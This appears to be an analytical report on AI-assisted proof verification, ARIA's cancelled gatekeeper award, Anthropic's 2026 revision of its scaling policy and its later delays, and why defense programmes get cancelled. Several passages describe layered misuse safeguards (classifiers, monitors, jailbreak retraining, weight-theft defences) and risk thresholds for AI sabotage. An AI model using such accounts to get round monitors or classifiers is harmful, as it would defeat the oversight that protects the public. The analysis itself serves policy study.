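Progress was quick. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early trial in which Claude completed many difficult steps but needed an expert to manage the project. By early 2026 the verification company Theorem had used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another. Theorem's *lf-lean* puts the human effort at about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. The task was unusually convenient because one definition of a correct translation applied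 to every statement. A June 2026 talk about the proof language Lean described a larger verification project in which Claude handled the routine cases but people still had to find new proof strategies (Lean, 2026).

Three months later Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic, several early attempts failed because the Claude agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how the theorems depended on one another and helped them choose what to prove next. That supports ARIA's decision to spend the money on tools, because the model was already good enough but needed a shared workspace to succeed.

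The largest test on real software came in October 2026, when Anthropic and Theorem published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. By comparison, verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

The project started from existing "fuzz tests", which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can't try every input, since even a 100-byte file has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions. Claude turned each test into a specification, for instance that no input up to a set size can cause a memory error. It then wrote a proof about the compiled code (the instructions the processor runs), which an independent program, Rocq, checked. Where Claude found a bug, it could repair the code and prove the new version. One bug in an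 image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, according to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* on the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина.

The same report counts 239 verified entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data. The proofs came to 180 million lines (Tom Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 750,000 per entry point. Nobody could review that many lines by reading them, so confidence in the result depends on the checker and the specifications.

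The forecast was right about AI's ability to write proofs. Less than a year after ARIA cancelled the award, commercial AI could write them on a scale that would have been impractical before. Several companies now sell or develop similar systems.

There is much less evidence for the other abilities. Proving properties of software does not require an AI to model a physical system, reason about uncertain events or train a verifiable controller. In May 2026 Ammann still wrote that an exact proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". She proposed training another network to find a compact certificate of stability that a small program could check.

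Dalrymple had predicted only that "many" of the abilities would arrive, but the original gatekeeper needed all four. If each had a 70% chance of arriving in time without the grant, the chance of getting all four would be 24% assuming independence, and at most 70% if general progress in AI produced them together. ARIA may have been right that an £18 million team would add little to commercial work on proofs, but wrong about the abilities that fewer companies had reason to develop.

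### Proving software correct and proving actions safe

Even for software, someone has to decide what to prove. In December 2026 Anthropic reported tests on 21 known bugs in which programs broke a rule they were supposed to follow. Using informal proofs, which no program checks, Claude Mythos 5 found all 21 bugs when researchers told it the rule, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, 2026).

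AI models are also getting better at finding bugs without being told the rule the code should follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug this way, and the much newer Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some newer models remembered older bugs from their training, but on the nine bugs that no model recalled, the number found still rose from zero to five. Even so, Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use a program, and a proof covers only the behaviour they thought to specify.

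The difficulty grows when the specification is about the physical world. A model of software can be nearly complete because the processor's instructions have exact definitions, whereas a model of a power grid is always a simplification.

| | Software library | Power-grid controller | General-purpose AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model has to describe | Processor instructions and memory | Generators, cables, weather and demand | Anything the agent might affect, including people |
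| A possible specification | No input up to a set size causes a memory error | The frequency stays in range with a stated probability | The agent causes no serious harm, which nobody can yet define mathematically |
| How a valid proof could mislead | The library has a fault of a kind nobody specified | The model omits a cause of failure | The model omits most of what matters |

The battery example has such an omission, because its world model leaves out how much energy the battery holds. If demand stayed high for long enough, the battery would run flat and the frequency would leave the safe range, even though every step of the proof was correct. A proof checker could not detect the mistake, because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the model. Dalrymple planned to have people audit the models and to monitor whether incoming measurements still matched them. Monitoring would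 reveal a flat battery, but perhaps too late to prevent a power cut.

A gatekeeper also needs assurance that the verified system is the one in use. Anthropic and its partners have built a prototype that addresses part of this problem by producing a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The proof would expose a company that secretly substituted a cheaper model, but it would not show that the reply was safe. The developers also could not promise that their paper, formal protocol and running code all matched.

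Dalrymple had limited the first gatekeepers to fields that scientists understood well, could measure in detail and could in principle predict. Grids and supply chains come close to meeting those conditions, but a general-purpose agent that answers email, writes software and negotiates with strangers does not, because its effects depend on how people respond. The 2024 plan for such agents was to keep the most powerful AI inside narrower, proven systems, but this required the international agreement that ARIA no longer expects in time.

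The cancellation removed no working protection, since no grid or hospital depended on a gatekeeper. Developers of general-purpose agents still rely on the testing and monitoring that Dalrymple considered inadequate in 2024. ARIA has set no new date for demonstrating a gatekeeper in a physical industry, although Ammann has not ruled out another call for applications in 2027.

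## Anthropic's commitments on future safeguards and their revision in 2026

ARIA cancelled its award because it expected other developers to supply the abilities it needed. Anthropic had made a stricter plan for safeguards that did not exist yet. In 2023 it promised to pause training or release if a model became dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026 it gave up the unconditional promise, partly because it thought one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards alone. Nine months later it delayed its next model even though it had dropped that promise.

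### The policy of 2023

The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for limiting catastrophic risks from its own models. The company wrote it for dangers that had not appeared yet but might appear quickly. If a model reached a specified capability, such as giving significant help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have specified safeguards in place or stop.

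Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, an ASL-2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge. If Anthropic could not apply the ASL-3 safeguards at once, it had to weaken the model deliberately or postpone its release. It could always postpone, since that required no new technology.

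In February 2025, Anthropic briefly delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet after its safety staff warned that the model might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he ordered further tests. The tests took almost a week and indicated that the model was less capable than the staff had feared, so Anthropic released it.

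The company had specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but intentionally left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. In announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had found it hard to choose safeguards for models several generations away and had hoped to fill in the details as it learned more. It also expected to need help, since protecting a model against misuse by a hostile state, for example, might be beyond any single company. Anthropic hoped that by the time such safeguards were needed, governments would see the danger and coordinate a response.

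The plan also needed tests that could show when a model had crossed a threshold, and those were immature too. The first policy called for a sixfold margin of scale between the models Anthropic had tested and any that might be dangerous. After a year, Anthropic admitted on its policy web page that its techniques could not predict this margin with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead (Anthropic, 2026). The second version of the policy, in October 2024, dropped the sixfold figure.

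### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It had published a plan for them seven months earlier, with four layers of protection against misuse:

1. Access controls give ordinary users the standard safeguards and let vetted partners, such as safety testers, work with adjusted ones.
2. Classifiers, which are separate AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, check each request and each answer. They score an answer while the main model is still writing it, so they can stop it partway.
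3. Slower monitors examine conversations afterwards. A small, cheap model can scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
4. When someone finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, staff retrain the classifiers to block it.

The plan also included measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Several people would have to approve access to the weights, and decoy copies would reveal intruders.

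Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released with these safeguards. The company applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. This is the policy's clearest success, because Anthropic had named a safeguard in advance and had it ready when a model seemed to need it. The company says the policy led it to develop better classifiers. Some competitors have since adopted similar ones for biological weapons.

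Anthropic also changed two requirements shortly before they would have applied. On 14 May 2025 it removed all sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to the change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. This argument about the threat is sensible, but Anthropic was judging a requirement it would soon have to meet.

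Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes a promise in Anthropic's 2023 policy to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic also dropped this promise in March 2025, two months before releasing Opus 4, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not naturally arrive in tidy levels. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated". The company later added that it had defined the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4, but it had not published the detailed warning tests it had also promised.

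### The security standard that nobody could meet

Strong safeguards against misuse do little to stop an attacker who can steal a model's weights, because the attacker can run the model without Anthropic's classifiers and retrain it to answer dangerous requests.

RAND's report on protecting model weights grades security from SL1 to SL5 according to the attacker it should stop. SL5 is meant to withstand the most capable cyber organisations in the world when stealing the weights is one of their top priorities. In practice, these are the intelligence services of major powers, which can recruit employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and exploit software flaws that nobody else has found. The company can't keep the weights offline, because they have to be loaded onto the computers that answer customers' questions.

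As Anthropic noted, RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic had left its own higher levels largely undefined, so it cited SL5 to illustrate how hard they might be to reach.

Later events suggest that an ordinary company is far from that standard. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by November 2026 Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many may have been minor, and Amodei said the number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. But an attacker with similar tools could have looked for the same flaws.

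### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version and gave three reasons.

The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. A larger trial in a real laboratory was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials finished, more powerful models were available. Two weeks before the new version, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and required more subjective judgement than it wanted.

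Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Finally, some requirements at the higher levels were very hard for one company to meet alone. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to satisfy, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of what its competitors did from what it thought the whole industry should do. The table summarizes the two lists as of July 2026.

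| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue convincingly that small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection | Argue the same for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
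| Sabotage sensitive work inside an AI company or government | Report on the models' behaviour, the monitoring and the remaining risk | Argue convincingly that the AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate AI research | Fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test for misalignment and publish risk reports | Argue convincingly that hostile states, company insiders and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

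The two lists differ most in the last row, where the industry recommendation is a demonstrated level of safety, while Anthropic's own plan consists of research, record-keeping and tests that might not achieve it. The company wrote that it could not on its own guarantee the safety of such advanced AI.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are at a similar stage and at least one is careless.

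Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets dated goals for its own safety work. The company describes these goals as targets that it will grade in public, not as hard commitments. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the same risk anyway, the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must also approve.

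### Later versions and the first grades

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Most of the changes were small, but the thresholds continued to change. In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which had referred to significant help with weapons far worse than COVID-19. The new version lowers the required harm to about that of COVID-19, but it requires a larger contribution from the AI, which must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists.

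The threshold for automating AI research was harder to define. Under the July version, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if automation has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the acceleration looks likely to continue. In Anthropic's example, a normal year of progress is worth a ninefold increase in computing power, so doubling the rate would make one year's progress worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

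In November 2026 the non-profit METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought AI itself was responsible for much of the increase, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. This does not establish that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because METR used a different baseline and a narrower measure of progress. But the estimate is close enough that whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold could depend on exactly how it is defined.

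The published grades have been good so far. In April 2026 Anthropic recorded two roadmap goals as complete, which were to launch its ambitious security research projects and to write an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. Both were activities that did not directly protect anyone.

A third, more demanding goal was to develop an in-house method for finding jailbreaks in Anthropic's chemical and biological classifiers that would do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find them. Anthropic was only moderately confident of success. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, using an automated system, which the company compared with bounties run between April and September.

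Anthropic sets goals it expects to achieve and grades its own progress, so a high success rate is unsurprising. The record is evidence that public targets can get safety work finished, but much weaker evidence that the work will be enough for the next models.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many critics accused Anthropic of abandoning its central commitment when keeping it became inconvenient. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people had relied on the old policy when making important decisions, and that breaking it makes later agreements between AI companies and governments harder. Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change before it had to act on it. A second post by Mowshowitz calls the new document a plan of action that Anthropic can rewrite at any time, which leaves outsiders to trust its judgement.

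Anthropic argues that keeping the promise would have made nobody safer. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". (The deadline was part of a separate dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude.) The company says that if it paused and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision within the company, thinks the original strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake.

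The argument that the promise was unachievable has a weakness. Anthropic had promised to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards, which it could always have done, rather than to reach a standard such as SL5 by a certain date. But it may have been unable to keep the promise and remain a leading AI company. The defence therefore depends on whether the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, even without the safeguards it once considered necessary.

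Suppose three companies have inadequately protected models, and each adds the same amount of risk. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total risk falls by a third. To justify continuing, that company would have to halve the risk from the other two through its research, its example or its influence on governments. If its own models were only half as risky as theirs, it would have to reduce the others' risk by a quarter. Stopping might achieve very little if all its customers moved to the other two.

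Anthropic has some influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the 2023 policy, and California and New York later required companies to publish them. But nobody has measured how much these frameworks reduced the risk, and a policy that Anthropic has weakened may be less persuasive to others. Mowshowitz also reports a test suggested by Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, under which Anthropic's experiment in governing itself will have largely failed if the company does not meet its own recommendations for the industry even while it is ahead.

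Anthropic stated in the new policy that the situation it feared, with one company pausing while careless rivals continued, had not yet arisen. It could have kept the old promise until that happened. By changing the policy early, the company avoided breaking the promise during a crisis, but it gave up whatever pressure the approaching deadline would have put on its own staff and on governments. It needed only its own board's approval to make the change, after consulting the trust.

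### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced two delays, which some news reports treated as one. In the first, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for a future model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that the company would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by January.

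The second concerns models that are closer to release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which it found were below the standard that more capable models require. The delay has no end date. It began later in the same month that Anthropic updated its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. The classifiers could still fall short after the automated search for jailbreaks that Anthropic completed in October, because finding a weakness in a classifier does not fix it.

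The company is using the time before pretraining to set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which should make the weights harder to steal. It is also replacing outside software with its own and improving the training data that shapes the model's behaviour. More than 100 employees are moving to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens who moved earlier.

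Outside forecasters expect the six-week training delay to have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a median estimate of two to three days, or 5–7% of the delay, from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The effect is small because researchers will keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so the later training run should produce a better model. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

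Another of Amodei's measures may have a larger effect. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving later models. Lifland estimates that repeating this wait with every such model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same forecasting model and find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore less reassuring than if they came from separate methods.

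These estimates measure only how far the training delay moves the threat date. Anthropic also wants the delay to give it time to get its security and alignment work ready before it trains this model. Six extra weeks could make a real difference to that work, even if the world reaches dangerous AI almost as soon as it would have otherwise. But if the company presents the delay as a way of slowing the whole field, two or three days is a fair measure of its value.

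The training delay is also hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the public never saw the original start date and will not see the new one. It adds that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October had disclosed a recent decision to delay pretraining by more than a month. This suggests that the delay is real, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but also that the decision was made before 30 November. METR and other evaluators who now have access similar to an employee's may be able to confirm when training starts.

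### Waiting compared with relaxing the requirement

Anthropic has now tried both options for dealing with unfinished safeguards. It relaxed the requirement in February and delayed the models in November. Which option works better depends partly on how long the safeguards will take compared with the company's lead over its rivals.

Suppose the leading company will have a dangerous capability in month 12 and its nearest rival in month 15, and that both will use adequate safeguards as soon as they exist. The table shows how long an unprotected model would be in use.

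| Safeguards ready | Leader goes ahead without them | Leader waits alone | Everyone waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 14 | 2 months | None | None |
| Month 24 | 12 months | 9 months | None |

If the safeguards are two months late, the leader can eliminate the exposure by waiting alone and still be first. With a year's delay, waiting alone removes only a quarter of the exposure and leaves the leader well behind. The example favors waiting, because a careless rival might not adopt the safeguards even when they were available.

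Anthropic's decisions broadly fit this pattern. It waited a week to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has written that the company held back Mythos from February to June 2026, giving up much of a lead of several months. The November training delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In each case, engineers could start the missing work immediately, and the company could hope to finish before a competitor overtook it. But Anthropic relaxed the requirement for the higher levels, where nobody could say how long the safeguards would take.

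The lead over China also matters, because a longer lead would let American companies wait longer together. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports slowing down but rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. It puts the American lead at six to 12 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that slowing down would shrink that lead less than many people assume, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. It estimates that they are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods.

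Lifland doubts that a wait this long would be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down slightly does not remove the danger.

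Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would discover this. The 2023 policy partly addressed this by setting thresholds that would trigger a pause whatever the company's leaders believed at the time. The current policy leaves Anthropic free to pause when it sees fit, as it did in November, and to resume when it sees fit, because the company has not committed to a published test that the new model's security or the improved classifiers must pass first.

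## What decides whether a measure is delayed, dropped or finished

Anthropic could relax its promise with its own board's approval, while American railways needed an act of Congress to move their deadline. The table compares the seven cases on who could stop the work and on five other points. It has nine rows because two cases each cover two programmes.

| Programme | What planners assumed | How much engineers had demonstrated at the start | Who could stop it | Stated reason for the outcome | Fallback | Result |
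|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant Pebbles | Industry could mass-produce cheap interceptors | Components, but no complete interceptor | The Pentagon and Congress | Congress cut the funding | Ground-based interceptors, still in planning | Ended in 1993 |
| Golden Dome's orbital interceptors | The technology exists and may prove affordable | Components, but no interception from orbit | The Pentagon, the president and Congress | No decision yet | "Other options" that officials have not named | Prototype competition under way |
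| Redesigned Kill Vehicle | Parts from another missile would suit a new role | Parts of a missile still in development | The Pentagon | Design faults were insurmountable or too expensive to correct | Old kill vehicles | Ended in 2019 |
| Future Combat Systems | A network and active protection could replace heavy armour | None of 52 critical technologies was mature | The defense secretary and Congress | Doubts about the design, the lessons of Iraq and the contract | Older vehicles | Vehicles ended in 2009 |
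| Positive train control | Railways could make the parts work together by 2015 | The principle, but not a system shared by many companies | Congress | The technical work needed more time | Crews, signals and some older train control | Finished in 2020, five years late |
| Impaired-driver detection | A passive sensor would be ready for a rule by 2024 | Prototype sensors | Congress, though the regulator can delay | Sensors make too many errors | Ignition interlocks for convicted drivers | No proposed rule by late October 2026 |
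| Superalignment | AI could soon do alignment research | A concept and a few early experiments | OpenAI's managers | Leaders favoured testing current models; the team's head blamed product priorities | Human feedback and existing tests | Ended in 2024 |
| ARIA's £18 million award | Four AI abilities needed a dedicated team | A concept | ARIA | Other developers would supply many of the abilities | Existing testing and monitoring | Ended in 2025 |
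| Anthropic's promise to pause | Safeguards would be ready in time, with help from governments | Detailed plans for the lower levels only | Anthropic's board | Unclear thresholds, slow governments and requirements too hard for one company | Existing safeguards and a voluntary pause | Relaxed in February 2026 |

All nine programmes are in the table because they depended on unproven technology, so they cannot show whether unproven technology makes failure more likely. A fair test would need programmes that started with proven technology, and some that started with unproven technology and finished without much publicity.

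Famous cases are also mostly failures. Only one of the nine measures has been finished, but cancellation is much less common among large weapon programmes in general. David McNicol of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that advises the Pentagon, counted 311 that entered full development between 1965 and 2009, of which 58, or 19%, were cancelled (*Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, 2018). Failures can also be undercounted, because a company can let a safety project lapse without telling anyone.

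### Three recent cancellations

In July 2026 GAO listed three programmes as terminated or about to be: the M10 Booker light tank, the Constellation frigate and the OCX control system for GPS. GAO attributed all three terminations to long delays caused by development problems the programmes could not overcome. Other evidence supports that explanation well for OCX, partly for the frigate and poorly for the tank.

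The Army started the Booker in 2018 to give infantry units a vehicle with a large gun. According to Army Times' *Dead on arrival Army pulls plug on M10 Booker light tank* (2025), the original idea was a vehicle that a C-130 could drop by parachute. The requirements then shifted towards firepower and survival on rough ground, and the finished design needed the much larger C-17. The Army completed live-fire tests in March 2025 and operational tests in April, according to *M10 Booker* by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E). It cancelled the vehicle in June, when initial production had already begun.

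The U.S. Army's announcement, *Army to cease procurement of M10 Booker Combat Vehicles* (2025), cited "current world events" and a wider reorganisation. A project poster from the Naval Postgraduate School acknowledges that the Booker missed technical and weight requirements, but gives a changed threat as the decisive reason. The war in Ukraine had shown how easily drones and modern munitions destroy thinly armoured tanks. Unstable requirements and a changed threat explain this cancellation better than immature technology does, since the Army could already build the vehicle.

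The frigate's main problem was that the Navy began building it before the design was stable. GAO had urged the Navy to consider finishing the design before starting the second ship. In November 2025 the Navy secretary cut the order from 20 ships to two, and by March 2026 the Navy had told the shipyard to stop ordering material for those two as well while it reviewed them. The Navy still planned to spend $2 billion on finding the yard other work and on training and keeping its staff.

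The U.S. Space Force cancelled OCX, its new ground control system for GPS, after it failed in tests with the rest of GPS. *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026) explains that the Space Force accepted the system from Raytheon in July 2025, after years of factory tests. When engineers then tested it with the satellites, receivers and other ground systems, they found problems serious enough to endanger the existing GPS service. The programme had cost about $6.27 billion by January 2026.

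The Space Force then compared the work remaining on OCX with what the old control system could already do. It had been improving the old system for ten years and concluded that further upgrades were a better use of the money. Technical failure put OCX in trouble, but without the old system to fall back on, the Pentagon might have had to keep paying for it. But GAO warned in October that the change could affect the launch, checkout and operation of new satellites, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO finds Pentagon GPS backup efforts fragmented*.

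### The Army's review of its failures

Official explanations are often too vague to identify a cause. In 2010 the Army secretary asked an independent panel to examine how the Army buys equipment. The panel interviewed more than 100 people, and its report, the U.S. Army's *Army Strong* (2011), covers 22 major programmes that the Army terminated between 1990 and 2010. The official reason was usually "affordability" or a "change in priorities", but panel members who knew the programmes found that the documented reasons were too general and sometimes contradicted the facts.

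From 2004, the Army spent between $3.3 billion and $3.8 billion a year, at least a third of its development budget, on programmes that it later cancelled. Future Combat Systems accounted for much of this, but even without it the share was about a quarter.

The panel found that a few programmes ended because the threat had changed. More often, several problems led to one another:

1. Planners expect budgets to grow, so they start more programmes than the Army can afford.
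2. To fit them all in, managers cut early prototypes and take unproven technology into full development.
3. Technical problems raise costs, and the Army stretches the schedule, which gives officials time to add new requirements.
4. The Army orders fewer units, the price of each one rises, and the programme loses its supporters.

On this account, immature technology, unstable requirements and lost sponsors are stages in a process that begins with an unrealistic budget. A reviewer would therefore blame a programme's technology at stage 2 but politics at stage 4.

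Optimistic bids make the process worse. The panel thought the Army had lost so many experienced evaluators that companies could outmatch those who remained. A more recent example is a replacement for the Stinger anti-aircraft missile. The contractors, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, rated some of its critical technologies as more mature than the Army's programme office did, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*. Officials were not certain why, but suggested the companies might have used a looser definition of maturity.

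A former chief executive told the panel, "We have not learned any new ways to go wrong." Lopez (2011) reported in *Army to implement 63 Decker-Wagner acquisition recommendations* that the Army had agreed to carry out 63 of the panel's recommendations. The Army started the Booker seven years later.

The panel's diagnosis is plausible, but a list of faults in cancelled programmes does not show how many successful programmes had the same faults. In a separate sample of 40 major Army programmes, the panel found that 68% were late and 23% had been cancelled. Even if every cancelled programme was also late, two-thirds of the late programmes were not cancelled. Most programmes were late, so lateness alone cannot explain why the Army cancelled some and kept others.

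### When governments cancel programmes

Large cost overruns do not explain cancellation well either. McNicol found that cost per unit, adjusted for changes in the number ordered, had grown by at least half in 10 of the 25 cancelled programmes with usable figures (40%) and in 43 of the 156 completed ones (28%). A difference that size could easily be due to chance. The figures probably understate cost growth in the cancelled programmes, because they stop at the last report before cancellation. Another 33 cancelled programmes had no usable figures.

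The timing of cancellations shows a clearer pattern, with most of the increase in two periods when the Pentagon's budget for buying equipment fell steeply. Cancellations averaged about 2.3 a year in 1986–94 and 2009–13, and about 0.7 a year in the rest of the half-century that McNicol studied. By 1994 the budget was 65% below its 1985 level after adjusting for inflation. Brilliant Pebbles ended in the earlier period and Future Combat Systems at the start of the later one.

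Other things changed along with budgets in those years. The Cold War ended during the earlier period, which removed both the main reason for several nuclear missile programmes and the money for them. Robert Gates, the defense secretary in 2009, was unusually willing to cancel programmes, and McNicol attributes two of that year's four cancellations to him. Tight budgets also cannot explain all of the Army's 22 terminations, since 15 came after 2000 and McNicol classes 2003–09 as boom years. The Redesigned Kill Vehicle is another exception, because Congress had given it extra money the year before the Pentagon stopped it.

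McNicol separates the decision to shrink the whole set of programmes from the decision about which ones to drop. When the budget falls, officials have to make cuts, but they may delay or stretch programmes instead of cancelling them. When they do cancel, they consider how well each programme is doing, how important it is and whether the threat remains. Officials may therefore cancel a programme over a technical failure that it could have survived had the budget not fallen.

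The loss of a sponsor is harder to measure. McNicol attributes 40% of cancellations to the defense secretary's office, 36% to the military services, 17% to Congress and 7% to the White House. But when he found no record of who made the decision, he assigned it to the defense secretary's office. A service may also cancel its own programme because it expects someone above it to do so and wants to control where the money goes. To outsiders, the sponsor seems to have lost interest, even though the pressure came from above.

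### The dispute over immature technology

GAO treats immature technology as a main cause of delays and overruns. According to Army Times, Shelby Oakley, who directs GAO's work on weapon buying, said programmes were using the Pentagon's fast track for maturing technology, which was "why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster". In GAO's best-known figures, development costs grew by an average of 34.9% for programmes that began with immature technology and 4.8% for those that began with mature technology.

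McNicol puts more weight on how much money was available when a programme began. He measures growth in unit cost, including development and production, from the start of full development. A Pentagon database he uses separates growth caused by decisions to buy a more or less capable system from growth caused by "mistakes", which include unrealistic plans, poor management and the cost of adjusting to outside events.

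| Full development began in | Funding at the time | Growth from changes in capability | Growth from mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–80 | Tight | 14% | 24% | 38% |
| 1981–86 | Generous | 11% | 4% | 14% |
| 1987–97 | Tight | 10% | 21% | 31% |

(The middle row does not add up exactly because of rounding.) Mistakes account for nearly all the difference between tight and generous years. According to McNicol, programmes compete harder for approval when money is scarce, and their sponsors promise more than the budget can buy. In an earlier study of 151 programmes, McNicol found that the funding climate had a large effect on unit costs, while changes in the Pentagon's buying rules since 1970 had no substantial or consistent effect.

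Cost growth depended on when a programme finished as well as when it began. Programmes that began and finished while budgets were tight had fairly low cost growth. Most of the overruns occurred in programmes that lasted into the next boom, when managers could get money to repair an unrealistic plan or add features. While money stayed scarce, an equally unrealistic plan could produce a system that met its budget but performed worse than planned. For a safety layer, that may be more dangerous than an overrun, because spending would look normal while the protection was weaker than people thought.

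The two sets of figures are compatible because they measure different things. McNicol estimates that production typically costs about five times as much as development, so development is about a sixth of the total. GAO's 30-point gap in development costs would therefore add only about five points to the total cost, unless immature technology also made production more expensive.

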